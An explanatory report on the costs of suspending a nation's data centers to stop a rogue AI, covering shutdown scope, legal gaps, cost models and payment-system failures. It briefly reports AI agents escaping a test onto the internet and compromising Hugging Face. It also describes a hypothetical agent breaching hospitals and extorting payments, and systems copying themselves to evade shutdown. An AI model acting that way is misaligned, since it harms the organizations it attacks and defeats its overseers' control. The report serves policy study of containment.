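# Economic and political costs of suspending a nation's data centers

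## What it would mean to suspend a nation's data centers

Suspending a nation's data centers means temporarily halting some or all of the computing done by servers on its territory, at a government's order or request. Researchers and officials discuss it mainly as a response to loss of control over artificial intelligence. They imagine that a government learns an AI system is acting outside anyone's control, and other states ask it to switch off the computers on its soil that the system is using or might use next. No country has suspended all its data centers, so evidence about the cost comes from outages and fires, a US government order against two AI models in June 2026, economic models, and the pandemic lockdowns, when governments also had to stop ordinary activity in response to uncertain warnings.

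*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A smaller event in July 2026 made such a loss of control seem less remote. During an internal test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) escaped onto the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

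*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide on demand. The proposal covers the most advanced AI, not ordinary computing such as email or payroll. Whether an actual order could stay that narrow depends on how companies arrange their computing.

### Data centers, cloud regions and hosted models

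A data center is a building that houses servers and the power, cooling and network links they need. Sizes vary widely. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that a site with 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a leading AI chip at the time, needs about 6 megawatts, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes. A site in the largest class can use more electricity than 80,000 households, according to *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026).

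A cloud region is a group of nearby data centers that one provider, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, runs as a unit and uses to rent computing to customers. A bank or hospital that has moved to the cloud keeps its programs and records in one or more regions, usually without knowing which building holds them. Careful customers pay for a second copy in another region, which protects them if one region fails but not if a government stops both.

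A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its provider's or a cloud company's servers and that people use over the internet. Most users of Claude, GPT and Gemini reach them this way. When the servers stop, everyone who depends on them loses the model at once, including users in other countries. A firm that runs a downloaded model on a machine in its own office could keep using it, because an order to data centers would not cover that machine.

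Developers train a model by running thousands of AI chips together for weeks or months to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference or serving, means applying those weights to each new request. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), notes that serving takes far less computing than training. The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore more numerous, smaller and harder to spot than the sites that could have produced it.

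The difference also matters for cost. Halting training delays future products, which few users would notice in the first week, while halting running systems takes away services that people are using that day. But an emergency order that covered only training would not stop a system that had already escaped, because that system is already running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) likewise concludes that once a dangerous model exists, authorities have to restrict inference, and limits on training matter less.

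### Four scopes of suspension

The narrowest suspension covers one model, and the United States has come close to ordering one. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both versions from everyone. It restored access in stages and redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, after training a filter against the safeguard bypass that the government had cited. The government was worried about people misusing the model, and nobody alleged that the model had escaped. The case still illustrates a single-model suspension because the order left the data centers and all other models alone.

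A broader order would cover all AI chips in the country, meaning the specialized processors that train and run large models. Scher and Thiergart identify these chips by the criteria in US export rules, which look at a chip's performance, its performance for its size, and whether the maker markets it for data centers. The order would stop every training run and every model hosted in the country, along with other work that uses the same chips, such as scientific simulation and some fraud detection. Ordinary servers would keep running. A doctor could still open a patient's record but couldn't use a locally hosted model to summarize it. Users might switch to models hosted abroad, unless other states had suspended theirs too.

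Suspending whole facilities, whether one building or an entire cloud region, is less selective because it stops everything inside, regardless of its purpose or owner. Gruetzemacher places action against a single data center in the mildest class of response and the shutdown of cloud regions in a more severe one. He doubts that a government would often need to close just two or three buildings, because a system that authorities cannot contain in one data center has probably spread across many, or consists of many agents working together. If he is right, the cost of a suspension would not rise smoothly as a crisis worsened, because a government could go from closing one building to closing a large part of its computing in a single decision.

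The widest scope is every data center in the country. Second copies in other domestic regions would go down with the originals, so companies would lose the main protection they have bought against ordinary outages. Gruetzemacher argues that people may not know where the escaped system is running, and that indiscriminate disruption may then be necessary. If they did know, it is hard to see why anyone would ask for a shutdown this wide. He warns that the loss of digital infrastructure could set off a supply chain catastrophe. The most extreme measure he considers is a shutdown of electric power and production, which he expects would disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. If the data centers were off but the grid stayed on, a hospital would still have light and working ventilators, but it might not have its records.

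### Why AI shares buildings with ordinary computing

Most data centers have historically had little to do with AI. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart, citing Goldman Sachs, wrote that more than 80 percent of data center power went to other work, and they expected most data centers to contain no AI chips. AI's share has grown since then, and some of the newest and largest sites do almost nothing else. An order suspending only those sites would spare most ordinary computing.

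Some data centers hold both AI chips and ordinary servers. Cloud providers place the two near each other because customers want a model close to the data it will work on. A hosted model also relies on ordinary servers to log users in, store their files and bill them. Many firms rent space in colocation data centers, where one company supplies the building, power and cooling, and dozens of tenants install their own machines. The operator often doesn't know what its tenants' machines are computing.

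Colgan and colleagues set their main example in a site of this kind. In their imagined case, a mid-sized firm adapts a leading model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments. If the authorities can trace the agent to the building but not to the tenant, they can stop it by cutting power to the whole site, but that would also shut down other tenants, such as a payroll company, a payment processor and a medical records firm. The operator could leave those tenants running if the authorities knew which machines to switch off. Much of the cost of a suspension therefore depends on how precisely the government can locate the danger, and it may know very little in the first hours.

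According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a simple shutdown works only if people identify the danger in time, can trace it to components within their reach, and can interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. The last condition is in doubt when an AI system shares a building with other systems, even if the first two hold. Shutdown also becomes harder as the AI system grows. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that very capable AI runs across multiple computers, so it cannot be shut off at a single point.

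### The ladder of responses

Cutting the power is the last thing a government would try. Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI as a ladder of six steps:

1. The developer, or the firm that deploys the system, detects and monitors its activity.
2. The developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system from the network or revokes its credentials, meaning the passwords and keys that give it access to other systems.
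3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data center's operator shuts down the facility.
5. Authorities compel internet carriers, exchange points and colocation operators to cut the facility's network connections.
6. The utility, grid operator or government disconnects the facility from the electrical grid.

Any of these steps can fail if the people who must act are unwilling, slow or deceived, or if the system has access or computing they do not control. Colgan and colleagues call the sixth step the least precise and most costly. It becomes relevant only when the earlier steps have failed.

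They also find that if the United States concluded tomorrow that it had to stop an escaped system by cutting its electricity, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law." Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) describes the obstacle as mainly legal, since lawmakers and regulators wrote the grid's rules without imagining that an industrial site might need to be disconnected urgently because of what its computers were doing to people thousands of miles away. Officials would realistically have to go to court, and an order might come too late to stop the system from copying itself elsewhere.

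The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, and in 2026 it used them in ways that could affect data centers. An October order allowed a power distributor to direct very large customers onto backup power to prevent blackouts, as Combs reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026). Grid operators had similar authority during the summer heat waves but said they had not needed it, according to Spotlight PA (2026). These orders protect the grid but would not stop an AI system running in a data center, because a data center that switches to its own generators keeps computing.

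The gap extends beyond electricity law. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that none of the American ones grants a power to halt an AI system in operation. The June order against Anthropic rested on export controls. Alan Rozenshtein argues in a Lawfare article, summarized in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Bills that would create shutdown powers are before Congress.

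The white paper's finding applies only to the United States, and other countries may give their ministers more direct control over utilities. It also covers only a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. Short of that, an American suspension would depend at first on companies agreeing to switch off their own equipment at their own expense. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, doubts that they would. He told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that cutting off a system locally is probably trivial as engineering, but that the competitive and operational costs discourage companies from doing it.

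### Economic and political costs

The economic costs of a suspension are what the country as a whole loses. Lost output, the easiest part to define, consists of direct losses to the organizations whose own systems stop and knock-on losses to their customers and suppliers. If a payroll company's servers are shut down, the fees it loses are a direct loss, and the output of a factory that closes because it cannot pay its staff is a knock-on loss.

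Suspending data centers could also seriously harm people in ways that output figures barely capture, such as by delaying an operation or causing a family to miss a welfare payment. In the past, this harm may have come mainly from stopping ordinary servers. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of critical infrastructure in the United States, so an order limited to AI chips could increasingly cause such harm too. Investment could also fall over time, because companies that build data centers can choose between countries, and some may avoid one whose government has suspended data centers before.

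Political costs fall on the people who make the decision. They include blame, organized opposition from the industries that lose money, and eventually loss of office. These costs are not necessarily proportional to the economic damage. A suspension that causes large losses spread thinly over millions of firms may provoke less anger than one that causes small losses but closes a children's hospital for a day. A minister who acts on a false alarm also can't defend the decision by pointing to a disaster it prevented.

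Refusing to act also carries political risk. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September 2026 poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. These results show support for caution, but the people who want a pause in development have not been asked to accept disruptions such as losing their bank's website for a week.

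Gruetzemacher expects the political difficulty to vary with the kind of measure. Automatic circuit breakers, which would halt a runaway system much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash, are politically easy to adopt because similar devices already exist. Preparations for deliberate, escalating shutdowns are politically difficult and need authorization at the national security level. He also argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the country can withstand it, so the expected economic damage affects the political decision to order one.

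## How the cost of a shutdown is estimated

No published estimate covers the suspension of every data center in a country. The closest figures are insurers' estimates of what they would owe if a large cloud provider failed, and estimates by campaigners and researchers of the cost of internet shutdowns that governments order during protests or elections. Economists also have general models of how a stoppage in one industry affects the rest. Each of these methods leaves out something that would matter in a full suspension, and their results can differ greatly.

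### Revenue at risk

Insurers usually start from revenue at risk, the part of a firm's daily income that depends on the computers that have stopped. The best-documented example is Lloyd's *Cloud Down* (2018), which the London insurance market produced with AIR Worldwide, a company that models disasters. AIR calculated the loss for each firm as follows:

cost per day = daily revenue × share of revenue from online business × gross profit ratio

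AIR took the second term, the share of sales made electronically, mostly from the US Census Bureau, which counts a sale as electronic if the buyer orders or negotiates over an electronic network. The share was 60.9 percent in manufacturing, 27.7 percent in wholesale and 6.4 percent in retail. The gross profit ratio is the part of revenue left after paying to produce the goods. AIR included it because a factory that stops production doesn't use up materials, though it still owes wages and rent. A manufacturer with revenue of $1 million a day and a gross profit ratio of 30 percent would lose about $183,000 a day.

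AIR then tracked how the loss changes over time. In its example, a company loses $1 a day for two days, until a backup plan cuts the loss to 60 cents a day. Its cloud service returns five days into the outage, and the loss falls steadily to zero over the next day. The total loss is $2.00 + $1.80 + $0.30, or $4.10.

AIR ran this calculation for 12.4 million American businesses. It matched them to their cloud providers using evidence such as internet address records and job advertisements, and used market shares where it had no such data. If one of the top US providers went down completely for three to six days, the businesses would lose about $15 billion, with a 95 percent interval of $11 billion to $19 billion. The interval reflects uncertainty about factors such as how fast firms recover, but not about whether online sales are a good measure of dependence on the cloud.

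AIR's results by industry suggest that its estimate understates the harm to industries that sell little online. Manufacturing accounts for $8.6 billion of the loss and wholesale and retail for $3.6 billion. Health care, public administration, utilities, agriculture and several other industries together account for about $32 million. Hospitals sell very little online, so they add little to the total, even if they can't treat patients safely without their records. The estimate for manufacturing may be too high, because some customers who normally order electronically could telephone instead. AIR also left out the cloud provider's own losses, legal claims and the cost of any data breach.

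The Lloyd's figures are now largely out of date, because firms have moved much more of their work to the cloud since 2018. Parametrix, which specializes in insurance against digital outages, published a newer estimate in July 2026 with the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses major cyber events. *The Cost of Downtime* (Parametrix, 2026) estimates that a 24-hour outage of Amazon's cloud region in Dublin would cost British companies about £1 billion in revenue, and an outage of its Northern Virginia region about £650 million. Both figures exclude knock-on losses.

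Accounts of the study differ on how many companies depend on the cloud. Parametrix's announcement gives the figure as more than 60 percent of British companies. Computer Weekly's *UK's largest businesses dangerously exposed to cloud outages* reports that only 11 percent depend on it for critical functions, but that the share is 64 percent when companies are weighted by revenue and over 80 percent in the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies on the London stock market. Parametrix's figure therefore appears to be weighted by revenue. Most British companies don't run critical functions in the cloud themselves, though many will have a bank or a supplier that does.

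Among large companies, dependence on the cloud is highest in health (91 percent) and in software and IT services (90 percent), followed by finance and transportation (both 76 percent). In manufacturing, retail and other sectors it ranges from 57 to 66 percent. This ranking is almost the reverse of the Lloyd's results, where health accounted for very little of the loss and manufacturing for more than half. The rankings differ largely because Parametrix looked at whether companies rely on the cloud for critical functions, while AIR looked at how much they sell online.

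The two regions that Parametrix identified as the largest risks, Dublin and Northern Virginia, are outside the United Kingdom. Both would keep running if the British government suspended every data center on its own territory. An Irish or American suspension, however, could cost British firms a great deal without any decision by the British government. National estimates of this kind therefore measure how much a country's firms depend on particular data centers, wherever those are, not the cost of shutting down the ones inside its borders.

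### How losses spread between industries

To include knock-on losses, economists use input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The inoperability input-output model adapts these tables to breakdowns. Inoperability is the share of its normal output that an industry has lost, from 0 (working normally) to 1 (stopped).

The model has three parts. The list c gives the inoperability that the event causes directly in each industry. The table A gives the share of one industry's output that disappears when another industry stops completely. The list q gives each industry's final inoperability after the effects have spread. Since every industry suffers its direct loss plus whatever it loses through the others, q = Aq + c. Solving for q gives

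q = (I − A)⁻¹c

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Divide the economy into computing and everything else. Suppose that the rest of the economy would lose 40 percent of its output if computing stopped, and that computing would lose 10 percent of its output if everything else stopped. A government then switches off half of all computing. The two equations are

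computing: q₁ = 0.1q₂ + 0.5

everything else: q₂ = 0.4q₁

The solution is q₁ = 0.52 and q₂ = 0.21, which means that computing loses 52% of its normal output and the rest of the economy loses 21%. The direct loss of 50% in computing lowers output in the rest of the economy by 20%. That lowers computing output by another 2 percentage points, which lowers output in the rest of the economy by another 0.8 points, and so on in smaller rounds. If computing normally produces £5 of every £100 of output, the direct loss is £2.50 and the total loss is £22.40, about nine times as much.

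That total depends heavily on the 40 percent, which nobody has measured for data centers. A firm's spending on computing doesn't show how much of its work would stop without it. A factory that has to close when its payroll service stops may spend very little on that service. An analyst might still estimate the share from spending, since input-output tables contain little else. If the rest of the economy spends 2 percent of the value of its output on computing, using 0.02 instead of 0.4 would reduce the total loss from £22.40 to about £3.50.

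The formula also fails in the case of most interest here, a complete shutdown of computing. With a direct loss of 1, the model gives an inoperability of 1.04, which means that computing loses 104 percent of its output. That is impossible, so the analyst has to cap the result by hand. The basic model also leaves out stocks, substitutes and the passage of time, so in it a warehouse with two weeks of goods loses output as quickly as a website.

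### Why a small industry can cause a large loss

Economists long had a good reason to judge an industry's importance by its sales. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, the first-order effect of a change in one industry's productivity depends only on the size of the change and on the industry's sales:

change in GDP ≈ (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × change in the industry's productivity

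If data centers had sales equal to 2 percent of GDP and their productivity fell by 10 percent, GDP would fall by 0.2 percent. The loss would be the same regardless of who their customers were or how badly those customers needed the data centers.

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) tests Hulten's theorem by comparing Walmart with the electricity industry. Almost anyone would expect a power failure to do more damage than Walmart closing, because most other businesses would have to stop without power, while Walmart's customers could shop elsewhere. But the theorem implies that an equal shock to either should do equal damage, because each has sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP.

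Hulten's theorem is correct, but "first-order" means that it holds exactly only for very small changes. When an input is hard to replace and becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers spend a larger share of their money on it. The industry's sales share, which Hulten treated as its importance, therefore grows as the shock gets worse. Baqaee and Farhi added a second-order term to capture this. In the simplest case, their correction amounts to using the average of the sales share before and after the shock:

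change in GDP ≈ ½ × (sales share before + sales share after) × change in productivity

Under Hulten's formula, the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.23 percent. The correction raises that estimate to 0.61 percent, nearly three times as much, which implies that oil's share of world spending had roughly quadrupled.

The same arithmetic works for a partial suspension of data centers. Economists measure these changes in logarithms, so halving an industry's productivity counts as a shock of 0.69. If the industry's sales share is 2 percent, Hulten's formula gives a loss of 1.4 percent of GDP. If firms bid up the price of the remaining computing until its share of spending reached 10 percent, the average share would be 6 percent and the loss would be 4.2 percent.

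Neither formula can estimate the cost of a complete suspension, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The correction also relies on prices, which a complete suspension would remove. Oil buyers in the 1970s could pay more for the oil that remained, so economists could infer its importance from the price. After a complete suspension, no computing would be for sale at any price. The loss would probably be much larger than the industry's sales, especially in the first days, before firms have had time to find another way of working. Studies that Baqaee and Farhi cite found that firms often have great difficulty replacing one input with another over periods of a few years or less.

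### Calculators for internet shutdowns

Governments have shut down the internet many times, and several organizations offer formulas or online calculators for estimating the cost. The most influential formula comes from *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (West 2016), a paper for the Brookings Institution, an American research organization. Darrell West examined 81 shutdowns in 19 countries over one year. For a national shutdown, he multiplied the country's GDP by the fraction of the year it lasted and by internet business's share of the economy. He then added 1.54 times the result to allow for effects elsewhere.

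West also calculated what a week without the internet would cost the United States. This is the closest anyone has come to estimating the cost of a national digital shutdown in a rich country. GDP was $18.4 trillion, internet business made up 6 percent of that, and a week is 1.9 percent of the year, so the direct loss would be about $21 billion. The multiplier would add about $33 billion, for a total of at least $54.1 billion.

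More than half of this total comes from the multiplier, which has a weak basis. It goes back to a 2009 estimate that each internet job supports 1.54 jobs elsewhere, and West applied this employment ratio to money. He regarded his results as conservative because they omit lost tax revenue, lower worker productivity and damage to business confidence. But they could be too high, because the formula does not account for purchases that customers only delay by a few days.

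Anyone can run this calculation online with the *Cost of Shutdown Tool* from NetBlocks, which monitors internet disruptions. The tool uses West's method for most of the world and another for sub-Saharan Africa, and NetBlocks describes the results as rough estimates. The latest listed update, from November 2021, uses economic data for 2020. When NetBlocks launched the tool, Constance Bommelaer de Leusse of the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the internet's development, pointed out that the tool could not quantify the harm to people from switching off the internet.

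Other estimates are much lower. Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* puts the loss at 1 percent of daily GDP for a country with medium connectivity and 0.4 percent for one with low connectivity. West's American example comes to about 15 percent. The United States does far more of its business online, which explains part of the difference.

*Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024) argued that the older formulas may overestimate the damage because they don't clearly separate the effects of a shutdown from those of other events that reduce output at the same time. Governments often cut the internet during riots or armed conflict, which would hurt the economy even without a shutdown. Using data on 92 countries, the paper estimated that each additional day of shutdown costs $86.58 per person on average.

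The Internet Society turned this approach into its NetLoss calculator. Its researchers first use conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns to predict how long shutdowns last. They then compare the predicted length with GDP, unemployment and foreign investment, while allowing for inflation, education and other national differences (Internet Society, 2025). The method is valid only if elections affect the economy through shutdowns alone. This is doubtful, because firms often postpone investment until they know who will govern.

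The Internet Society's worked example estimates that a ten-day total shutdown in India in 2021 would cost $83 million, about 0.03 percent of what the country produced in ten days. At $86.58 per person per day, the organization's average for 92 countries, India's 1.4 billion people would lose more than $120 billion a day, over four times the country's daily output. The average may not apply to India, and the worked example uses an assumed coefficient, but the two calculations still differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. The calculator also multiplies the loss by the share of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type. The estimate for a total shutdown is therefore lower if the government also blocked many individual apps that year, even though blocking them does not reduce the damage.

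An internet shutdown also differs physically from a suspension of data centers. A shutdown cuts people off from servers that are still running, and a company with its own computers on site can continue some of its work. A suspension would turn off the domestic servers, and someone would have to restart them, but internet connections would still work, so people could reach services hosted abroad.

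### From one region for a day to every provider for a week

The British figures allow a rough estimate of what a much wider suspension might cost. Suppose several governments together shut down for a week every cloud region that British firms use.

The upper bound on a shutdown's cost is everything the country produces while it lasts. The British government's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* equates £14.7 billion with 0.5 percent of GDP, which implies annual GDP of about £2.9 trillion, or £8 billion a day. *Cybercrime*, a parliamentary answer by a Treasury minister (Rigby, 2026), equates £30 billion with 1.1 percent of GDP on a 2022 estimate, which implies about £7.5 billion a day.

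The cost of losing Dublin alone sets the lower bound, since losing every region should cost at least as much. West's formula gives a figure between the lower and upper bounds. He used an estimate that internet business made up 12.4 percent of British GDP, the highest share of any country he listed.

| Event | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia region, one day | Parametrix's estimate | £650 million of revenue |
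| Dublin region, one day | Parametrix's estimate | £1 billion of revenue |
| Every provider, one week, lower bound | 7 × £1 billion | £7 billion of revenue |
| Every provider, one week, West's formula | £56 billion × 12.4% × 2.54 | £18 billion of GDP |
| Every provider, one week, upper bound | 7 × £8 billion | £56 billion of GDP |

The highest figure is eight times the lowest, but the lowest measures revenue and the highest measures GDP. Revenue includes the cost of goods that a firm buys from others, while GDP counts only the value that the firm adds. If half of the lost revenue were value added, the lower bound would be £3.5 billion of GDP. The upper bound is a safe limit on the output lost during the week, but it is far too high as a forecast, because much of the work in farming, construction and personal care would continue. It excludes losses after the week ends and any harm to people.

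The estimates for Dublin and Virginia add up to £1.65 billion a day, close to the figure in Insurance Day's *UK cloud service outage event loss could reach £1.7bn*. This sum can't be used as a lower bound, because some firms need both regions to operate and their losses would be counted twice.

### Where simple scaling fails

The largest problem with scaling up an estimate from one region is that firms lose their alternatives in a national suspension. Baqaee and Farhi found that industries are hard to substitute for one another, while firms within the same industry usually compete and can take over each other's customers. When one cloud provider fails, its rivals absorb some of the shock, but a suspension hits the whole industry at once.

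AIR's estimate for Lloyd's assumed that 80 percent of companies with revenue over $1 billion, and half of smaller ones, would have a backup plan working within a week, and that the plan would reduce their losses by 30 to 50 percent. Some of these plans involved switching to another cloud provider, which would be impossible in a full suspension. Plans to go back to paper would still work. Without a backup, the company in AIR's illustration would lose $5.50 instead of $4.10, about a third more.

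In the Lloyd's report, AIR argued that adding up the losses from separate failures always gives a higher total than the loss from everything failing together, because the sum counts some work twice. This is true when a firm needs both systems at the same time, but not when one system is the backup for the other, as with a firm that keeps a second copy in another region. Adding up the estimates for single regions would miss what such a firm loses when both regions fail.

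West's formula treats every day as equally costly. In AIR's results, however, an outage of a top provider costs $5.9 billion if it lasts half a day to a day and $23.8 billion if it lasts 5.5 to 11 days, so an outage eleven times as long costs only four times as much. Much of the cost of a short outage comes from the recovery, which happens once however long the outage lasts. If Parametrix's £1 billion includes such a recovery, multiplying it by seven counts the recovery seven times.

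In a full suspension, however, the daily loss could rise as the days pass. AIR assumed that manufacturers would lose nothing for the first 12 hours because they keep stocks. Stocks of goods, cash and medicine last for different lengths of time, and a business that could manage for two days may have to close on the fifth. There are few long outages to check this against. Lloyd's lists 74 outages at four cloud providers between 2009 and 2015, of which only five lasted a day and a half or longer and none lasted more than five days.

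Some sales missed during a shutdown are only postponed. A customer who can't order a sofa on Tuesday may order it the following week, but a hotel can't later sell a room that was empty on Tuesday night. Revenue-at-risk formulas count both sales as lost, so they tend to exaggerate the cost of short interruptions. Official output figures avoid this problem if they cover a long enough period. After a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, Rigby told Parliament that the fall in car manufacturing had reduced Britain's GDP for September by 0.17 percent. That is roughly £400 million, but the factories may have made up some of it in later months.

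Restarting also takes time. AIR assumed that companies need one to seven days, with an average of 2.7, to return to normal after their cloud service comes back. South Korea's government needed weeks to restore its services after a fire at a single state data center in 2025. A restart can also cause further damage, as it did in an Amazon outage in April 2011 that Lloyd's describes. A mistake during routine maintenance cut storage servers off from one another. When engineers restored the network, all the servers began making new copies of their data at once and quickly filled the available space. Their repeated requests for more space overwhelmed the system that managed storage for the whole region, so a fault in one part of the region spread to the others. Amazon had to bring in and install more servers, and its engineers finished the last manual repairs more than three days after the outage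 began. Amazon's other regions were working normally, so its engineers had only one region to repair.

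## Banking, payments and financial markets

Most money exists only as entries in banks' computer records, and a payment is a change to those entries. A suspension limited to AI chips would not affect the records or most payments, although banks that use large AI models to detect fraud would have to return to simpler checks. A suspension of entire data centers would stop payments directly. If it included data centers that banks own, it would also affect banks that have never moved to the cloud.

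### How a payment reaches its destination

A card payment in a shop usually takes a few seconds and passes through several companies' computers:

1. The shop's terminal reads the card and sends the amount to the acquirer, the bank or payment company that serves the shop. The acquirer's servers may be in its own data center or in the cloud.
2. The acquirer forwards the request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, whose data centers identify the bank that issued the card.
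3. The issuing bank's servers check the balance and the risk of fraud, reserve the money and send an approval back along the same route.
4. Later, often overnight, the network's computers add up what the banks owe one another. The banks settle the difference, and the acquirer pays the shop.

If only the issuing bank is offline, the card network can approve some payments on its behalf, under rules the bank has set in advance. But this stand-in service runs in the network's own data centers, which the shop's acquirer must still be able to reach.

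When a customer makes a bank transfer, their app contacts the bank's web servers, which many banks rent from a cloud provider. Those servers pass the instruction to the ledger, the master record of accounts, which older banks often keep on large computers in their own data centers. The bank checks the balance and sends a message through the payment system that links the country's banks. The other bank then credits the recipient's account, often within seconds. The banks settle with each other through accounts at the central bank, whose ledger also runs on servers.

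Some of a bank's services can fail while others keep working. In March 2026, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank in the United Arab Emirates lost its mobile app and contact center for about 48 hours, but its branches, cash machines, cards and web banking kept working (ADCB, 2026). First Abu Dhabi Bank, Emirates NBD and Emirates Islamic also had trouble with digital or phone services, according to The National's *Phone banking and digital apps of some UAE banks disrupted* (2026).

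The disruption came just after Iranian strikes hit data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company. Kahn (2026) attributes outages in banking and payments to the strikes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. The strikes probably caused the four banks' outages, but this is not certain. ADCB gave no cause when it restored its app, and The National could not establish one in *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption* (2026). ADCB's customers could still pay by card while the app was down, but a nationwide suspension would stop the card system as well.

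### What would fail in minutes, a day and a week

No country that pays mostly by card and app is known to have lost all its payment systems for a week, so the likely order of failures has to be inferred from how the systems work.

Within minutes, shops would start refusing cards that need the bank's approval. Cash machines would stop too, because they check the customer's balance before paying out. Stock exchanges use computers in data centers to match buyers with sellers, so trading would stop. Markets abroad would stay open, and a pension fund's foreign investments could lose value while the fund was unable to sell them.

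Within a day, banks would have trouble settling what they owe each other. If Bank A's customers have sent £100 million to Bank B's customers, and £90 million has gone the other way, Bank A owes Bank B the £10 million difference. If the suspension comes before the banks settle, Bank B's customers may already have spent money that Bank B has not received. Some payment systems make banks set money aside to cover this gap. Clearing houses, which guarantee trades in financial markets, face a similar risk. They collect collateral every day from members whose positions have lost value, and they could not calculate or collect it with their servers off.

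Many British employers pay wages through Bacs, a system that takes three working days to process a payment. An employer that submitted its payroll the day before a suspension wouldn't know whether its staff would be paid on time.

Profitable firms could also run out of liquidity, the money available to pay bills when they are due. For example, a wholesaler with £50,000 in the bank might expect £320,000 from shops on Monday and owe suppliers £300,000 on Tuesday. If payments stop on Monday morning and restart on Thursday, its bank might process the suppliers' bills before the shops' money arrives, and the wholesaler would miss a payment even though it is owed more than enough to cover it.

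After a week, the damage would probably spread to credit and trade. Suppliers that normally give customers 30 days to pay might demand cash, because they could no longer tell which customers could pay later. Exporters often ship goods only after a bank has guaranteed payment, so some cargo would wait in port. People who had been unable to check their balances for days might rush to withdraw money when the banks reopened. Even a healthy bank can't repay everyone at once, because it has lent out most of its deposits.

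A government could reduce some of this harm by declaring a bank holiday and limiting withdrawals afterward. The holiday would postpone many payment deadlines, but the government could not require foreign creditors to wait.

### Cash and offline card payments

Cash payments don't need a server, but most people would have to manage with the notes they already had, because cash machines and branch staff check balances in the same ledger, which would be offline. A branch could pay out small sums against identification and a paper receipt, at the risk that some customers would visit several branches to collect more than once. Shops could pay their staff with the notes they took in, so cash would keep circulating, but it would be of little use for paying a supplier in another city.

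Some card terminals can approve a purchase without contacting the bank and store the record until the connection returns. Banks and card networks limit the size of these purchases and how many a customer can make before the card must contact the bank again. Many cards and terminals do not allow offline approval.

Offline approval, where it works, could keep sales of food and fuel going for a few days. But shops would not receive the money until the systems restarted, so they would have to restock on credit. If a customer turned out to have no money, the bank or the shop would bear the loss, depending on their contract.

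### The Amazon outage of October 2025

British banks had a much milder version of these problems on October 20, 2025, when AWS's Northern Virginia region failed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to software that maintains the region's address records, which other programs use to find DynamoDB, a database many AWS services rely on. One copy of the software had fallen behind and overwrote the new addresses with old ones. Another copy then deleted the old ones as outdated, which left the database with no address.

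The failure began at 7:48 a.m. British time. Engineers restored the addresses in about two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted fourteen and a half. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost routine contact with many of them. It had so many servers to reconnect that its requests expired before it could finish, and each expired request added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers had to limit new work and restart the managing computers selectively.

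Virtual servers that customers had started before the outage kept running throughout. After a suspension, AWS would have to restart all of them and would depend on the same kind of management system to do so.

The Amazon Web Services outage hit Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, three banks in the same group. They were back online after several hours, according to the IET's *MPs question resilience of UK banking systems after AWS failure*. Financial Institutions News reported that the outage also restricted access to the London Stock Exchange Group's data services. According to Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025), a minister told Parliament that it had affected the Home Office and the agencies responsible for driver licensing, welfare and tax. Nine days after the outage, the government did not know the cost.

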